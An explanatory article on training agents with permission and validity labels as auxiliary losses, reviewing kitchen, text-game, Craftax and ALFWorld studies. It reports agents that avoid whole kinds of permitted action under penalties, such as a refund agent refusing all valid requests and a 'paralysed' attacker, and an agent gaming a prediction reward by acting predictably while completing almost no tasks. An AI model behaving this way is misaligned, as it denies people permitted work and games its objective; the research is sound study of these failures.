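# Training agents to predict which actions are allowed, and whether it makes them follow rules

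## Permission labels, demonstrations and rewards as training signals

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes a situation, takes an action, observes the result and acts again. Chess engines are agents, and so are the planners that steer driverless cars and the language models that answer customers and issue refunds. The part of an agent that does the choosing is its policy: a learned function that maps a situation, or state, to a choice of action. In practice the function gives each action a probability. (A company's rules for its staff are something else, and go by the name of written policy.)

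Most policies are now neural networks. Most of such a network is an encoder, which turns raw input, such as pixels, a board position or the text of a conversation, into a list of numbers called features. One or more small output layers, called heads, compute outputs from these features. One head can produce the policy's output while another predicts something else. Training either head can affect the other because both use the same features.

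Developers train policies mainly in two ways. In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations, such as the moves of strong players or the steering of human drivers. In reinforcement learning, the agent has no demonstrations to copy. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that receives a representation of the current state s and executes an action from the set A(s), so the available actions can vary from state to state. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) points out that working algorithms usually treat every action as available in every state.

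A permission label supplies the missing information by marking whether a given action is allowed in a given state. The label can come from the rules of a game, a person, or a program that checks actions against written rules. Training an agent on these labels might plausibly make it break rules less often, including in situations unlike its training. The way the training works gives some reason both to expect this and to doubt it.

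### The training objective

A network learns by gradient descent. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and each training step moves the network's parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. To train on permission labels as well, developers add a second loss to the first:

L = L_main + λ · L_permission

The training loss is the sum L_main + λ L_permission, where L_main is the imitation or reinforcement learning loss and λ sets the weight of L_permission. L_permission is an auxiliary loss, an extra objective whose output can be ignored once the agent is running. In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) write the general form of this sum with separate parameters for the shared encoder (θ), the main task's head (φ_main) and the extra head (φ_aux).

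With permission labels, the natural choice for the second term is a binary cross-entropy over all the actions in the state:

L_permission = − Σ_a [ y(s,a) · log q(s,a) + (1 − y(s,a)) · log(1 − q(s,a)) ]

Here y(s,a) is 1 if action a is allowed in state s and 0 otherwise, and q(s,a) is the permission head's estimate of the probability that the action is allowed. Every action adds its own penalty to the sum, whether or not anyone has ever taken it. The penalty is close to zero when q(s,a) is close to y(s,a), and it grows without limit as q(s,a) approaches the opposite label.

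### Four actions and 100 demonstrations

Suppose a customer returns a pair of shoes after 45 days, and the shop's written policy allows cash refunds only within 30 days. The shop has 100 recordings of staff handling this situation. Staff offered store credit in 70 of them and called a manager in 30. They never turned the customer away, which the policy allows but staff dislike doing, and they never paid cash, which the policy forbids. An agent learning by trial and error receives the customer's rating as its reward.

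| Action | Times demonstrated | Reward if tried | Permission label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer store credit | 70 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Call a manager | 30 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Turn the customer away | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Pay cash | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The imitation loss, averaged over the recordings, is −0.7 log π(credit) − 0.3 log π(manager), where π is the probability that the policy gives an action. The other two actions, turning the customer away and paying cash, do not appear in it. They affect the loss only because the four probabilities must add up to one, so any probability given to them leaves less for the demonstrated actions. The loss is therefore lowest at 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0. The gradient on an action's score is its current probability minus its share of the demonstrations. If a network starts with 0.25 on each action, the gradient is 0.25 for both undemonstrated actions, so training pushes both down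 equally. Swapping their names would not change the loss, however many more recordings were added in the same proportions.

Recordings of other situations can help. If staff often pay cash at 20 days and never at 45, the network can learn that difference, but the recordings don't show whether it comes from a rule, a habit or chance.

The permission labels separate the two actions from the first training step. If the permission head starts at 0.5 for every action, its gradient is −0.5 for turning the customer away and +0.5 for paying cash, which moves the two estimates in opposite directions.

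Each trial gives the agent a reward score only for the action it tried, and here the scores are misleading because paying cash has the highest one in the table. Someone could subtract a penalty for improper refunds, but they would need to know which refunds are improper, which is the same knowledge a label records. The agent would also have to pay out some cash before it learned anything from the penalty. Labels are incomplete too, because three of the four actions are labeled 1, which doesn't rank store credit above sending the customer home. Labels can therefore supplement a demonstration or a reward but can hardly replace one.

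L_permission does not contain φ_main, so its gradient with respect to the policy head is zero. The labels train the permission head to tell the two actions apart, and they change the encoder (θ), but they do not directly train the policy head, which chooses the action. If the store-credit system is down and no manager is on shift, the policy must choose between two actions that the demonstrations treated alike. Because of the labels, the encoder may have a clear feature for "past the refund deadline", but whether the policy head uses that feature depends on what it learned from L_main. The network can therefore rate a cash refund as 99% likely to be forbidden and still issue it.

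### Impossible actions and forbidden ones

A forbidden action is one that would succeed but that a rule prohibits, such as paying a customer cash after 45 days. An invalid action is one that the environment refuses or ignores, such as trying to open a door that does not exist. Both can carry the label 0, and they are easy to confuse.

The theory of affordances shows the difference neatly. The psychologist James Gibson used the word for the possibilities of action that an environment offers to a particular creature; water affords swimming to a fish. Khetarpal and colleagues turn this into a definition for reinforcement learning. Each action a gets an intent I_a(s), the distribution of next states that the action ought to bring about. The intent counts as satisfied in state s, to a degree ε, if

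d( I_a(s), P(· | s,a) ) ≤ ε

where P(· | s,a) is the distribution of next states that the action really produces and d is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. The affordances are a set of state-action pairs that pass this test. In a grid of cells, "move left" passes almost everywhere and fails beside the left wall, where the agent stays put.

Their example is a coffee machine, which affords making coffee because the attempt succeeds, even if the agent should be going to sleep and the reward for drinking coffee is negative. By the same reasoning, the shop's till affords the cash refund. Learning affordances perfectly would therefore not teach an agent the 30-day rule.

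Invalid actions are easy to label, because a program can try each one and check whether anything happened. Ordinary reward also discourages them, because they waste a turn. Trying a forbidden action doesn't show that it is forbidden, so the label has to come from someone who knows the rule, and the reward may encourage the action. Success with invalid actions therefore shows that a network can learn which actions are valid in which states, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent will give up reward to follow a rule.

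### Three uses for the same labels

The simplest use, described so far, is to train with L_permission and then ignore or delete the permission head when the agent runs. Any improvement in the agent's behavior must then come from the loss's effect on the encoder.

A developer can also keep the head and use it as a learned mask, which sets the probability of every action that the head classifies as disallowed to zero before the agent chooses. A mask applied during training also alters the gradients. Suppose that on the day without store credit, the policy gives a probability of 0.6 to paying cash and 0.4 to turning the customer away. Without a mask, the agent breaks the rule six times in ten. With a mask and q(cash) at 0.01, it never does. But if the situation is so unusual that the head puts q(cash) at 0.7, the mask doesn't block the payment and the agent breaks the rule as often as before.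 Even when the violation rate is low, the policy may have learned nothing, because the mask can block violations on its own.

Developers can also use the labels to select training examples, for instance by removing every demonstration that contains a forbidden action. This keeps the agent from copying bad behaviour. It cannot solve the shop's problem, because the recordings contained no forbidden actions to remove and the problem was that they included nothing about cash.

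Khetarpal and colleagues filtered actions both in training and at run time, but for a model that predicts where an agent will end up, not for a policy. Their agent moved around a box divided by an impassable wall. A classifier learned which moves would achieve at least one intent, and the prediction model trained only on those that passed. At run time, the classifier screened each query before it reached the model. The test used a displacement of 0.75, while displacements in training never exceeded 0.5. For moves away from the wall, all five filtered models made good predictions, compared with one of five ordinary models. For moves into the wall, an ordinary model predicted that the agent would pass through, while the classifier blocked the query to the filtered model.

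Five runs and a visual inspection are modest evidence. The filtered model did well partly because its task was easier. It only had to learn that the agent moves by the displacement applied. Without the classifier, the model would presumably send the agent through the wall too, so training on filtered data can leave a component dependent on the filter.

### Why an extra task might help

Training networks on an extra task goes back to around 1990, when Suddarth and Kergosien added outputs to small networks as "hints" about the rules behind the function they wanted the networks to learn. Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2019) recount in *Terminal Prediction as an Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that in one minimal network the extra task removed local minima, where training can get stuck.

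*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) is the classic treatment of the idea. In one experiment, some networks learned only to steer from simulated road images. Others were trained on the same images but had eight further outputs, including the positions of the centre line and the road's edges, which shared one hidden layer with the steering output. The extra outputs cut the steering error by 16% compared with the best single-task networks and by 28% compared with the average. Networks trained only to steer often didn't use lane markings, which are small, sometimes absent and variable in appearance. A network that must also locate the markings has to learn features for them, and the steering output can use those features.

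A refund deadline is a small detail in a long conversation, and a policy trained on demonstrations may never need it. The hope is that training on permission labels makes the encoder represent such details. Labels also supply more signal per state, because they give a target for every action instead of only the action taken. According to Caruana, a network trained on two tasks can also average out errors in their labels if the tasks depend on the same feature and the errors are independent.

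Extra outputs might help for reasons unrelated to their content, such as adding noise that improves learning. Caruana tested for this by shuffling the extra labels among the training examples, which preserves their overall distribution but destroys their connection to the input, and the benefit disappeared. An experiment with permission labels can use the same control. If shuffled labels reduce violations as much as real ones do, the agent has not learned anything from the rules.

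*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to large game-playing agents. One of the extra heads used three recent frames to predict whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. This prediction served only to shape the agent's features, not to choose its actions. Together with two other auxiliary objectives, it raised the average score on 13 levels of a 3D maze game from 54% to 87% of an expert human's. That is strong evidence that a signal used only in training can change what an agent does. However, this signal was about reward, which the main loss already trained the policy to increase, and the main loss may not train a policy to follow a prohibition.

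### Why it might hurt

The main danger of adding an auxiliary task is that it can work against the main one. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a single parameter θ, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². At θ = −20 both gradients point the same way, so the auxiliary task speeds up training. At θ = 5 they point in opposite directions and, with equal weights, cancel, so training stops there and never reaches 10, the value that minimizes the main loss. In real image classifiers too, when the main and auxiliary categories had little in common, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, training on both gave lower accuracy on the main category than training on it alone.

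Their remedy is to skip the auxiliary gradient whenever it points against the main one. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) uses a gentler version, which removes only the opposing component and caps the rest at the size of the main gradient. Both methods prioritise the main task, which may be the wrong priority for rule-following. If the reward favours the cash refund and the labels mark it as prohibited, the gradients could well conflict in the states where the rule matters most, and skipping the auxiliary gradient there would discard the labels' training signal.

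An extra task can also fill the encoder with useless detail. Jaderberg and colleagues tried an auxiliary loss that made the network reconstruct its input image. Learning was faster at first, but the final scores were lower than with no extra task, probably because training focused on parts of the image that were irrelevant to the reward. Labels for hundreds of actions that never come up in practice might have a similar effect. Results also vary a lot between environments. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an auxiliary prediction task that was crucial in some environments and harmful in others, and conjectures that it helps where the reward carries little information.

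Much then hangs on λ. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, worked out its effect exactly for a simple linear network with noisy labels and a small learning rate. Relative to training on the main task alone, the error is

1 − ρ² · λ(1 − λ) / (1 + λ)

where ρ is the correlation between the two tasks. The best weight is √2 − 1, about 0.41, whatever the correlation. At that weight the error falls by 17% if the tasks coincide, by about 4% if ρ is 0.5 and not at all if they are unrelated. At λ = 1 the gain is gone, and beyond that the extra task does harm. Two assumptions limit what this implies for rules. The same network is optimal for both tasks, so a true conflict cannot arise, and the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

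In practice people try several weights. Kartal and colleagues added the task of predicting how near a game was to its end, and tried four weights on two Atari games. Learning was worse at 1 and more erratic at 0.25, and they settled on 0.5. This is close to 0.41, but probably by coincidence, since the right weight depends on the units of each loss. In the maze game, Jaderberg and colleagues used a weight of 1 for predicting rewards and between 0.01 and 0.1 for another auxiliary task.

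### Measuring whether an agent follows rules

The obvious measure of rule-following is the violation rate, which can be the share of actions that break a rule or the share of episodes that contain a violation. The two can differ widely, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without knowing which it is. If each action has an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule, about 40% of 50-action episodes will contain at least one violation.

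A worse problem is that an agent can reach a violation rate of zero by doing nothing. Kartal and colleagues describe a mild version in Pommerman, a game in which players place bombs that can also kill the player who placed them. The only reward comes at the end of the game, and early in training agents mostly blow themselves up, so they commonly learn never to place a bomb. This prevents the accidents, but it also leaves the agent unable to defeat an opponent by skill. The agent still wins sometimes because its opponent blows itself up, so its success rate can also make it look better than it is. Avoidance, which means giving up a whole kind of action, including its permitted uses, also occurs in language-model agents trained on rules.

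In the shop example, suppose 100 customers ask for cash refunds, 60 within the deadline and 40 past it. One agent never pays anybody. Another pays 57 of the 60 customers who are entitled to a refund and 2 of the 40 who are not. The first agent has fewer violations per episode, 0% against 2%, but it is useless because it refuses every valid request. Scoring the two groups of customers separately makes this visible: the first agent pays 0% of both valid and invalid requests, while the second pays 95% of valid requests and 5% of invalid ones. This requires test cases on both sides of the rule, preferably ones that differ only in the fact that determines whether the action is allowed. If the agent runs behind a learned mask, the test also needs a second pass with the mask removed, because only that pass measures the policy on its own.

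## Household robots and text games: the first validity losses

Simulators can label invalid actions with almost no effort, and two early experiments used such labels to add an extra loss to an agent's training. One agent answered questions by searching simulated kitchens, and the other played text adventures. Both did far better with the extra loss, although neither comparison isolates its effect as well as it seems to.

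### Answering questions in a simulated kitchen

In *IQA*, Gordon, Kembhavi and colleagues (2017) built an agent that answers questions about a kitchen, such as whether it contains bread or how many forks it has. The agent can't see the answer from where it starts, so it has to move around and open things. A planner chooses the next task, such as going to a spot, opening an object or giving the answer, and lower-level programs carry it out. Many of the planner's choices fail, because a cabinet won't open if it is out of view, already open or more than a metre away, and some destinations are inside a wall.

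Gordon and colleagues trained the planner with reinforcement learning. Its reward depended on whether the answer was right, with a bonus for exploring more of the room, a small penalty for each time step and a penalty for each invalid action. They also added a supervised loss that trained the planner to predict, at each step, which of its high-level actions were possible. The simulator supplied the correct label for every action. Gordon and colleagues present these predictions as an aid to training, not as a filter on the planner's choices.

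To test the loss, they removed it and kept the penalty. The agents trained in 25 kitchens, and the figures below come from five other kitchens.

| Result in unseen kitchens | Existence questions | Counting questions | Spatial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid actions, no validity loss | 22.7% | 23.3% | 22.3% |
| Invalid actions, with loss, learned navigation | 14.3% | 12.0% | 12.7% |
| Invalid actions, with loss, perfect navigation | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
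| Correct answers, no loss, perfect navigation | 62.7% | 20.7% | 62.3% |
| Correct answers, with loss, perfect navigation | 73.0% | 45.4% | 71.4% |
| Steps per episode, no loss, perfect navigation | 8.9 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Steps per episode, with loss, perfect navigation | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.3 |

Removing the loss lowered accuracy by 9 to 25 percentage points. On counting questions, the planner trained without the loss scored below the 27% that an agent would get by always giving the most common answer. It hardly explored, and answered after seven to nine steps.

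The effect on invalid actions is less certain. Gordon and colleagues say the loss roughly halved them, which fits a comparison with the planner that had the loss and learned navigation. But the planner without the loss had perfect navigation in the accuracy test. If the same planner produced the 22–23% figures, it should be compared with the planner that had both the loss and perfect navigation, whose rate was 3–4%. The loss would then have removed more than 80% of invalid actions.

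That is a rate per action, and the episodes had very different lengths. Multiplying the rates by the episode lengths, again assuming perfect navigation for both planners, gives about two invalid actions per episode without the loss and between one and two with it. So the planner with the loss made nearly as many mistakes per episode, but over a search four to seven times as long. The loss seems to have helped the agent explore without constantly failing, but a count of episodes with at least one invalid action might have shown little improvement.

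The test kitchens were new, so the benefit extended beyond the training rooms, at least to other kitchens in the same simulator. Gordon and colleagues also compared accuracy in familiar and new kitchens, but only for planners trained with the loss. With a learned object detector, accuracy on existence questions fell from 68% in familiar kitchens to 63% in new ones, while accuracy on the other two kinds barely changed. With perfect detection, accuracy fell from 74% to 66% on spatial questions and rose from 25% to 32% on counting questions. Without the same figures for a planner that lacked the loss, we can't tell whether the loss helped the agent generalise or simply helped it everywhere.

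### Why a penalty teaches so little per step

Every planner in this experiment received a penalty for invalid actions, so the validity loss supplied the same kind of information faster.

When a reinforcement learning agent tries action a, a standard update changes the score z_b of each action b by an amount proportional to

A · (1[b = a] − π(b))

where A, the advantage, is how much better the result was than expected, and 1[b = a] is 1 for the action that the agent tried and 0 for the rest. Suppose the planner has ten actions, six of them impossible, and gives each a probability of 0.1. It tries an impossible one and gets A = −1. The score of that action changes by −0.9, and the scores of the other nine each rise by 0.1. Five of those nine are impossible too. The update can't distinguish them from the four that would have worked, because the agent has tried only one action.

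The validity loss has a target for all ten actions, so if the predictions start at 0.5, a single visit pushes six of them down and four up. With the penalty, the agent has to try each impossible action at least once, and it tries an action with a probability of 1% about once in 100 visits. The penalty is also mixed with everything else that affects A, such as the exploration bonus and the eventual answer. But the validity predictions are a separate output, so they can improve the planner's choices only through the features that both use, as with the permission head in the shop example.

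### Text adventures with a hundred million commands

This difference matters more when there are more actions. In *Zork1*, an early text adventure, the player types commands such as "open mailbox" and the game describes what happens. The game recognises 697 words, which makes about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ possible five-word commands. *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, 2020) introduced an agent, KG-A2C, that chooses one of 237 templates, such as "put _ in _", and then fills in the blanks. This reduces the number of possible commands to about 115 million, almost all of which still do nothing.

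KG-A2C keeps a graph of the places and objects it has encountered, and a mask normally lets it fill the blanks in a template only with objects in that graph. To label the valid templates, the researchers used a tool that detects which commands would change the state of the game. They trained the agent on both the object and template labels with cross-entropy losses. In its standard form, the template loss has the same form as L_permission, but uses the policy's own probabilities instead of the permission head's estimates. The kitchen agent predicted validity with a separate output, whereas training on these labels directly changes the probabilities KG-A2C uses to pick commands. With k valid templates, the loss is lowest when each has probability 1/k and the rest have zero. On its own, this loss would therefore train an agent to type valid commands at random, so the reward has to make some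 of them more likely than others.

The object labels are cruder because an object counts as valid if it is in the agent's graph. A valid label for a lantern means that the agent has come across one, but a particular command using it may still fail.

The full agent scored 34 of a possible 350 points in *Zork1*, compared with 9.9 for an earlier agent with the same access to valid commands. When Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht removed the object mask, the network that reads the graph, or both, the agent still reached about 34. When they removed the validity losses, it scored nothing in the same number of training steps.

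In the same test, they also changed which commands the agent's entropy term covered. Like many such agents, KG-A2C has this term to keep it from settling on one course of action too early. The term encourages the agent to spread its probability across commands. In the full agent it covered only valid commands, but in the agent without the validity losses it covered all of them, so training encouraged that agent to spread its choices over millions of useless commands. The zero shows that the agent needed information about validity from somewhere, but not how much of the benefit came from the losses. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht also trained and tested each agent on the same game, so their results provide little evidence about unfamiliar situations.

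### Penalties that make an agent give up

Increasing the penalty to speed up learning can make agents avoid an action entirely, as the Pommerman agents did when they stopped placing bombs.

Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, ran into this with a simulated attacker that had to take over machines in a ten-machine network. The attacker could exploit weaknesses to obtain passwords and then use a "connect" action to take over another machine. Connecting requires the right combination of machine, port and credentials, and many combinations are invalid. Whenever the attacker chose an invalid action, the software carried out a random valid one instead. The researchers compared three ways of scoring these attempts:

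| Reward after an invalid action | Attacker's score |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0 |
| Whatever the random replacement earned | 283 |
| 0 | 359 |

The penalised attacker used only actions that always worked and never chose "connect", so it couldn't move through the network. Kunz and colleagues describe it as paralysed. This is pure avoidance, since the attacker presumably made almost no invalid actions but was useless. The results come from a single learning algorithm and an unusual set-up with random replacements, so the exact scores deserve little weight. Still, the penalty was only 1 point, while the other attackers earned hundreds.

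The kitchen planner without the validity loss may have done something similar. Answering ended the episode and stopped the penalties, which might be part of why that planner answered so soon.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) also reports that penalties worked poorly as the number of invalid actions grew, and that penalised agents sometimes struggled to earn any reward, while masks kept working. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that discouraging an action where it is invalid, as penalties do, can also suppress it in unvisited states where it is valid.

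### Language-model agents in 2026

Agents in household and shopping simulations are now often language models, which have learned from text that a fridge can be opened, for example, before they are trained in the simulator. In *PGPO*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models in ALFWorld, where the agent does household chores by typing commands, and in WebShop, a simulated online store. The agent earned 10 points for completing a task and lost 0.1 for each invalid action. Over all of training, 0.33% of actions in ALFWorld and 1.69% in WebShop were invalid. In the last 30 training steps, the rates were 0.04% and 0.13%.

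These rates are far below the kitchen agent's, but the task is also much easier in one respect, because the prompt lists every available action at every step and the model only has to copy one. Such lists are common. The ALFWorld prompt in *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) also includes one, with an instruction to pick an action from it word for word. Zheng and colleagues report no run without the penalty, so the list may be the main reason the rates are low.

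Language models without training in the simulator can attempt many invalid actions. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Progress and Feasibility*, measured an invalid-action rate of 17% for GPT-4o in ALFWorld. Adding guidance drawn from successful attempts, without a check on validity, raised the share of completed tasks from 77% to 86% but also raised the invalid-action rate to 26%. The models and prompts differ from those of Zheng and colleagues, so the difference between the two studies' results doesn't measure the effect of training.

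Wen and colleagues also tried writing rules about validity into the prompt. On 50 tasks, this cut invalid actions from 22% to 12%, but completed tasks fell from 88% to 84%. They attribute the fall to overly cautious behaviour, though it amounts to only two tasks and could be chance. When small programs checked each action before the agent took it, the invalid rate fell to 11% and completion rose to 94%.

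If the penalty did help in ALFWorld and WebShop, 0.1 points probably mattered beside a reward of 10 because of how these agents train. GRPO, a common method, has the agent attempt the same task several times, then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose eight attempts all fail, and one of them includes a single invalid action. The scores are seven zeros and one −0.1, which puts the attempt with the invalid action about 2.6 standard deviations below average. A penalty of 10 would give the same number. If half the attempts succeed, the same 0.1 shifts a score by only about 0.02 standard deviations.

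Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, gives a general proof that when every attempt in a group fails and the attempts differ only in one small reward or penalty, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out its size. Zheng and colleagues also divide by a standard deviation, although they compare actions taken from the same situation. Their penalty was therefore probably strong early in training, when most attempts failed, and weak later on.

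### What remains for a validity loss

A validity loss can improve almost nothing when an agent can see the list of available actions, because the list in effect gives it all the labels that the loss would train it to predict. If 0.04% of actions are invalid and errors are independent, only about 2% of 50-step episodes would contain an invalid action.

A validity loss might still help where labels exist during training but not afterwards. In an ALFWorld example from *RewardFlow* (2026), the environment rejects "go to cabinet 1" when the agent has just gone there. The command is well formed and names a real cabinet, so an agent without the list of allowed actions has to keep track of where it is. A validity loss could train it to do that. *CWM* (2026) instead trains a separate model to screen out infeasible actions, but then the policy itself need not learn which actions are feasible.

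None of this helps directly with forbidden actions such as the late cash refund, which would appear on the list too.

Anyone who adds a validity loss to a language-model agent should also check whether any benefit comes from the labels. Wang trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in ALFWorld with an auxiliary loss for predicting what the agent would observe next. Averaged over three runs, the loss raised the share of completed tasks from about 47% to 61%. But when Wang replaced the correct targets with shuffled ones or random words, the average was 66%. Extra training on the same data without any such targets didn't help, so the benefit seems to have come from adding a prediction task, whatever its content. In Caruana's steering experiments, by contrast, shuffling the labels removed the benefit.

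It also matters whether the agent learns to predict through a loss or a reward. When Wang rewarded correct predictions, the agent settled into behaviour with predictable results, and it ended up predicting perfectly but completing almost no tasks. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation prevented this collapse, but the agent still did no better than one trained without the reward.

Neither Gordon and colleagues nor Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht report a test with shuffled labels. In KG-A2C the labels directly affect which commands the agent chooses, so wrong labels would probably have hurt performance. The kitchen agent predicted validity as a separate output, so some of its gain may have had nothing to do with validity.

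## Craftax and MiniHack: predicting feasible actions while learning from reward

The kitchen and *Zork1* experiments each compared an agent trained with a validity loss to one trained without it, but the agents may also have differed in other ways. Zabounidis and colleagues ran a larger and more careful set of experiments in 2026. They trained agents with and without a mask, added a validity loss to some of them, and then tested the agents without the true mask.

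Most of the experiments used Craftax, a survival game that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) designed to run fast enough for a billion steps of play in about an hour. The agent explores nine floors of randomly generated terrain, gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. It can choose any of 43 actions at every step, but usually only five to eight of them do anything. The rest waste a turn without penalty. The agent earns between 1 and 8 points for each goal it achieves, up to a total of 226, and loses 0.1 for every point of damage. The second game, MiniHack Corridor-5, has 11 actions and gives 1 point for reaching a staircase through a series of rooms and doors.

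Zabounidis and colleagues wrote code that uses the game's internal state to work out which actions are valid. Descending, for example, is valid only if the player is standing on a ladder leading down and has killed eight monsters on that floor. Nearly all the actions the code rules out are ones the player can't carry out. Walking into lava is an exception. In Craftax-Classic, a simpler version of the game, the code marks this move as invalid even though the player can make it and end the episode. This is a little closer to a forbidden action, although the agent gets no reward for it.

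### What a mask does to the gradient

A policy network gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. A mask replaces the score of each invalid action with a huge negative number, which makes its probability practically zero.

In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón give an example in which four actions have equal scores, so each has a probability of 0.25. The agent tries the first action and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the gradient on the four scores is 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If a mask removes the third action as invalid, the other three each have a probability of one third, and the gradient is 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. They prove that the gradient computed with the mask is correct for the masked policy, because in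 any given state the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. When they masked the agent's choices but left the mask out of the gradient, agents took 49% of their training to solve the largest map in a strategy game, compared with 18% when the gradient included the mask.

Because the third number is zero, a masked action gets no direct correction in the states where it is invalid, so its score there depends on what the network learns elsewhere. In Craftax, masked agents learned to descend when they stood on a ladder. Since the network treats similar states similarly, this also raised the score for descending in other states. Early in training, the raw policy gave descending a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was impossible. This does no harm while the mask is on, but it causes trouble later.

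### How unmasked training suppresses valid actions

An agent without a mask has the opposite problem. It starts far from any ladder and wastes a few turns trying to descend. Training lowers the score for descending in those states, and because the features are shared, the score also drops on ladders the agent has not reached yet.

Zabounidis and colleagues prove a theorem about this for policies whose scores are linear in the features, so that z_a(s) = φ(s) · w_a, where φ(s) is the list of features and w_a is a list of weights for action a. The theorem has two conditions. The first is that a is invalid, and worse than the best valid action, in every state visited so far. The second is that the features of the unvisited state s* overlap with those of the visited states:

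φ(s*) · E[ c(s) φ(s) ] > 0, where c(s) = π(a|s) · |A(s,a)|

The average E runs over visited states, and A is the advantage, as before. Under these conditions, each training step lowers the score of a at s* by κ, which is the overlap multiplied by the learning rate. If K is the sum of these reductions and the network started with equal scores for all n actions, then

π(a|s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

Lowering one action's score raises others, and the changes to the n scores at s* add up to zero. Because the exponential function is convex, the exponentials of these changes sum to at least n. The exponential of the change for a is e^(−K), and dividing it by the sum gives the bound.

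The second condition is easy to meet. A state with a ladder underfoot shares its surroundings, health and inventory with the state one step away. Many networks also use non-negative features, so the overlap can't be negative.

With 43 actions, the probability of descending starts at 1/43, or about 0.023. In the unmasked agent, the probability of descending when on a ladder fell below 0.0001 within 50 million steps. The bound guarantees a fall of that size once K reaches about 5.5. An agent standing on a ladder would then choose about 10,000 actions, on average, before it descended once. In MiniHack, the probability of opening a door when there was one to open fell from 0.09 to below 0.001.

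The danger of the lower floors can't be the main explanation, because the masked agents faced the same monsters for the same rewards, and their probability of descending on a ladder stayed between about 0.5 and 1. Matthews and colleagues noticed that early Craftax agents usually died soon after descending and learned to avoid going down, but they raised the rewards for harder goals to counteract this.

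The theorem is weaker than it may look, partly because its bound is exponential in K rather than in training time. Each reduction is proportional to π(a|s), the action's current probability in visited states, so the reductions shrink as the action becomes rare. With a single visited state and a constant advantage, the probability would fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps. The proof assumes fixed features, although a real encoder changes throughout training. It also no longer applies once the agent has stood on a ladder where descending works.

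The entropy term, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices spread out, does not solve the problem. In an earlier version of the paper, Zabounidis and colleagues derive the minimum below which this term keeps the probability from falling, exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ))), where r_max is the largest reward, β is the weight of the entropy term and γ is the discount on future rewards. The largest agent used β = 0.002 and γ = 0.999, so even with a maximum reward of 1, the minimum would be e^(−500,000), which is too small to offer any protection. In the conference version, they write that the entropy term gives no direct update in unvisited states and resists suppression only after the agent arrives there.

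Suppression slowed learning more than it reduced final skill. Early in training, the unmasked agents chose valid actions on fewer than 15% of steps, about the same as random choice. The probability of descending stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million steps, roughly a tenth of the training run, and then recovered. By the end, the unmasked agents were only slightly behind the masked ones.

### Feasibility heads and their losses

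To teach the encoder about validity, Zabounidis and colleagues gave the network one small linear head for each action, which predicts whether that action is valid in the current state. The shop example used the same arrangement, but with permission instead of validity. During training, their code supplied the correct labels, and they added the classification loss, multiplied by λ, to the loss of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When the heads are used as a learned mask, they block any action whose predicted probability of being valid is below 0.5.

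With plain cross-entropy, much of the training goes to easy cases, because most actions are obviously invalid in most states. Zabounidis and colleagues tried two alternatives. One was focal loss, a method from image recognition that multiplies each action's cross-entropy by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the head gives the correct label. A prediction with p = 0.5 gets a multiplier of 0.25, and one with p = 0.99 gets 0.0001, so training focuses on the cases the network predicts poorly.

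But focal loss cares equally about an action that the agent takes constantly and one that it would never take. The second loss, which they call KL-balanced, keeps the focal multiplier and adds a weight for each action:

w_a = π(a|s) · | log π_true(a|s) − log π_pred(a|s) |

Here π_true is the policy under the true mask and π_pred is the policy under the learned mask. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1 in each state. If the heads wrongly block two actions, one that the policy would choose 80% of the time and another that it would choose 1% of the time, the first mistake gets at least 80 times the weight of the second.

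This makes sense for a mask that must work with the agent's current behavior. It could be a drawback for rules about rare situations, because the heads get little training on actions that the policy is currently very unlikely to take.

### Scores with and without the true mask

The experiment had four training conditions: no mask, a mask alone, a mask with focal loss, and a mask with the KL-balanced loss. Zabounidis and colleagues tried each with a simple network without memory, a recurrent network with memory, and a larger hybrid that includes a transformer layer. Every number below is an average over four training runs on the full version of Craftax.

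| Training | Mask at run time | Simple | Recurrent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | None | 26.9 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Mask only | True mask | 30.4 | 38.3 | 45.6 |
| Mask only | True mask removed | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Mask and focal loss | True mask | 24.6 | 39.2 | 45.0 |
| Mask and focal loss | Learned mask | 13.7 | 27.5 | 21.2 |
| Mask and KL-balanced loss | True mask | 28.7 | 38.1 | 48.8 |
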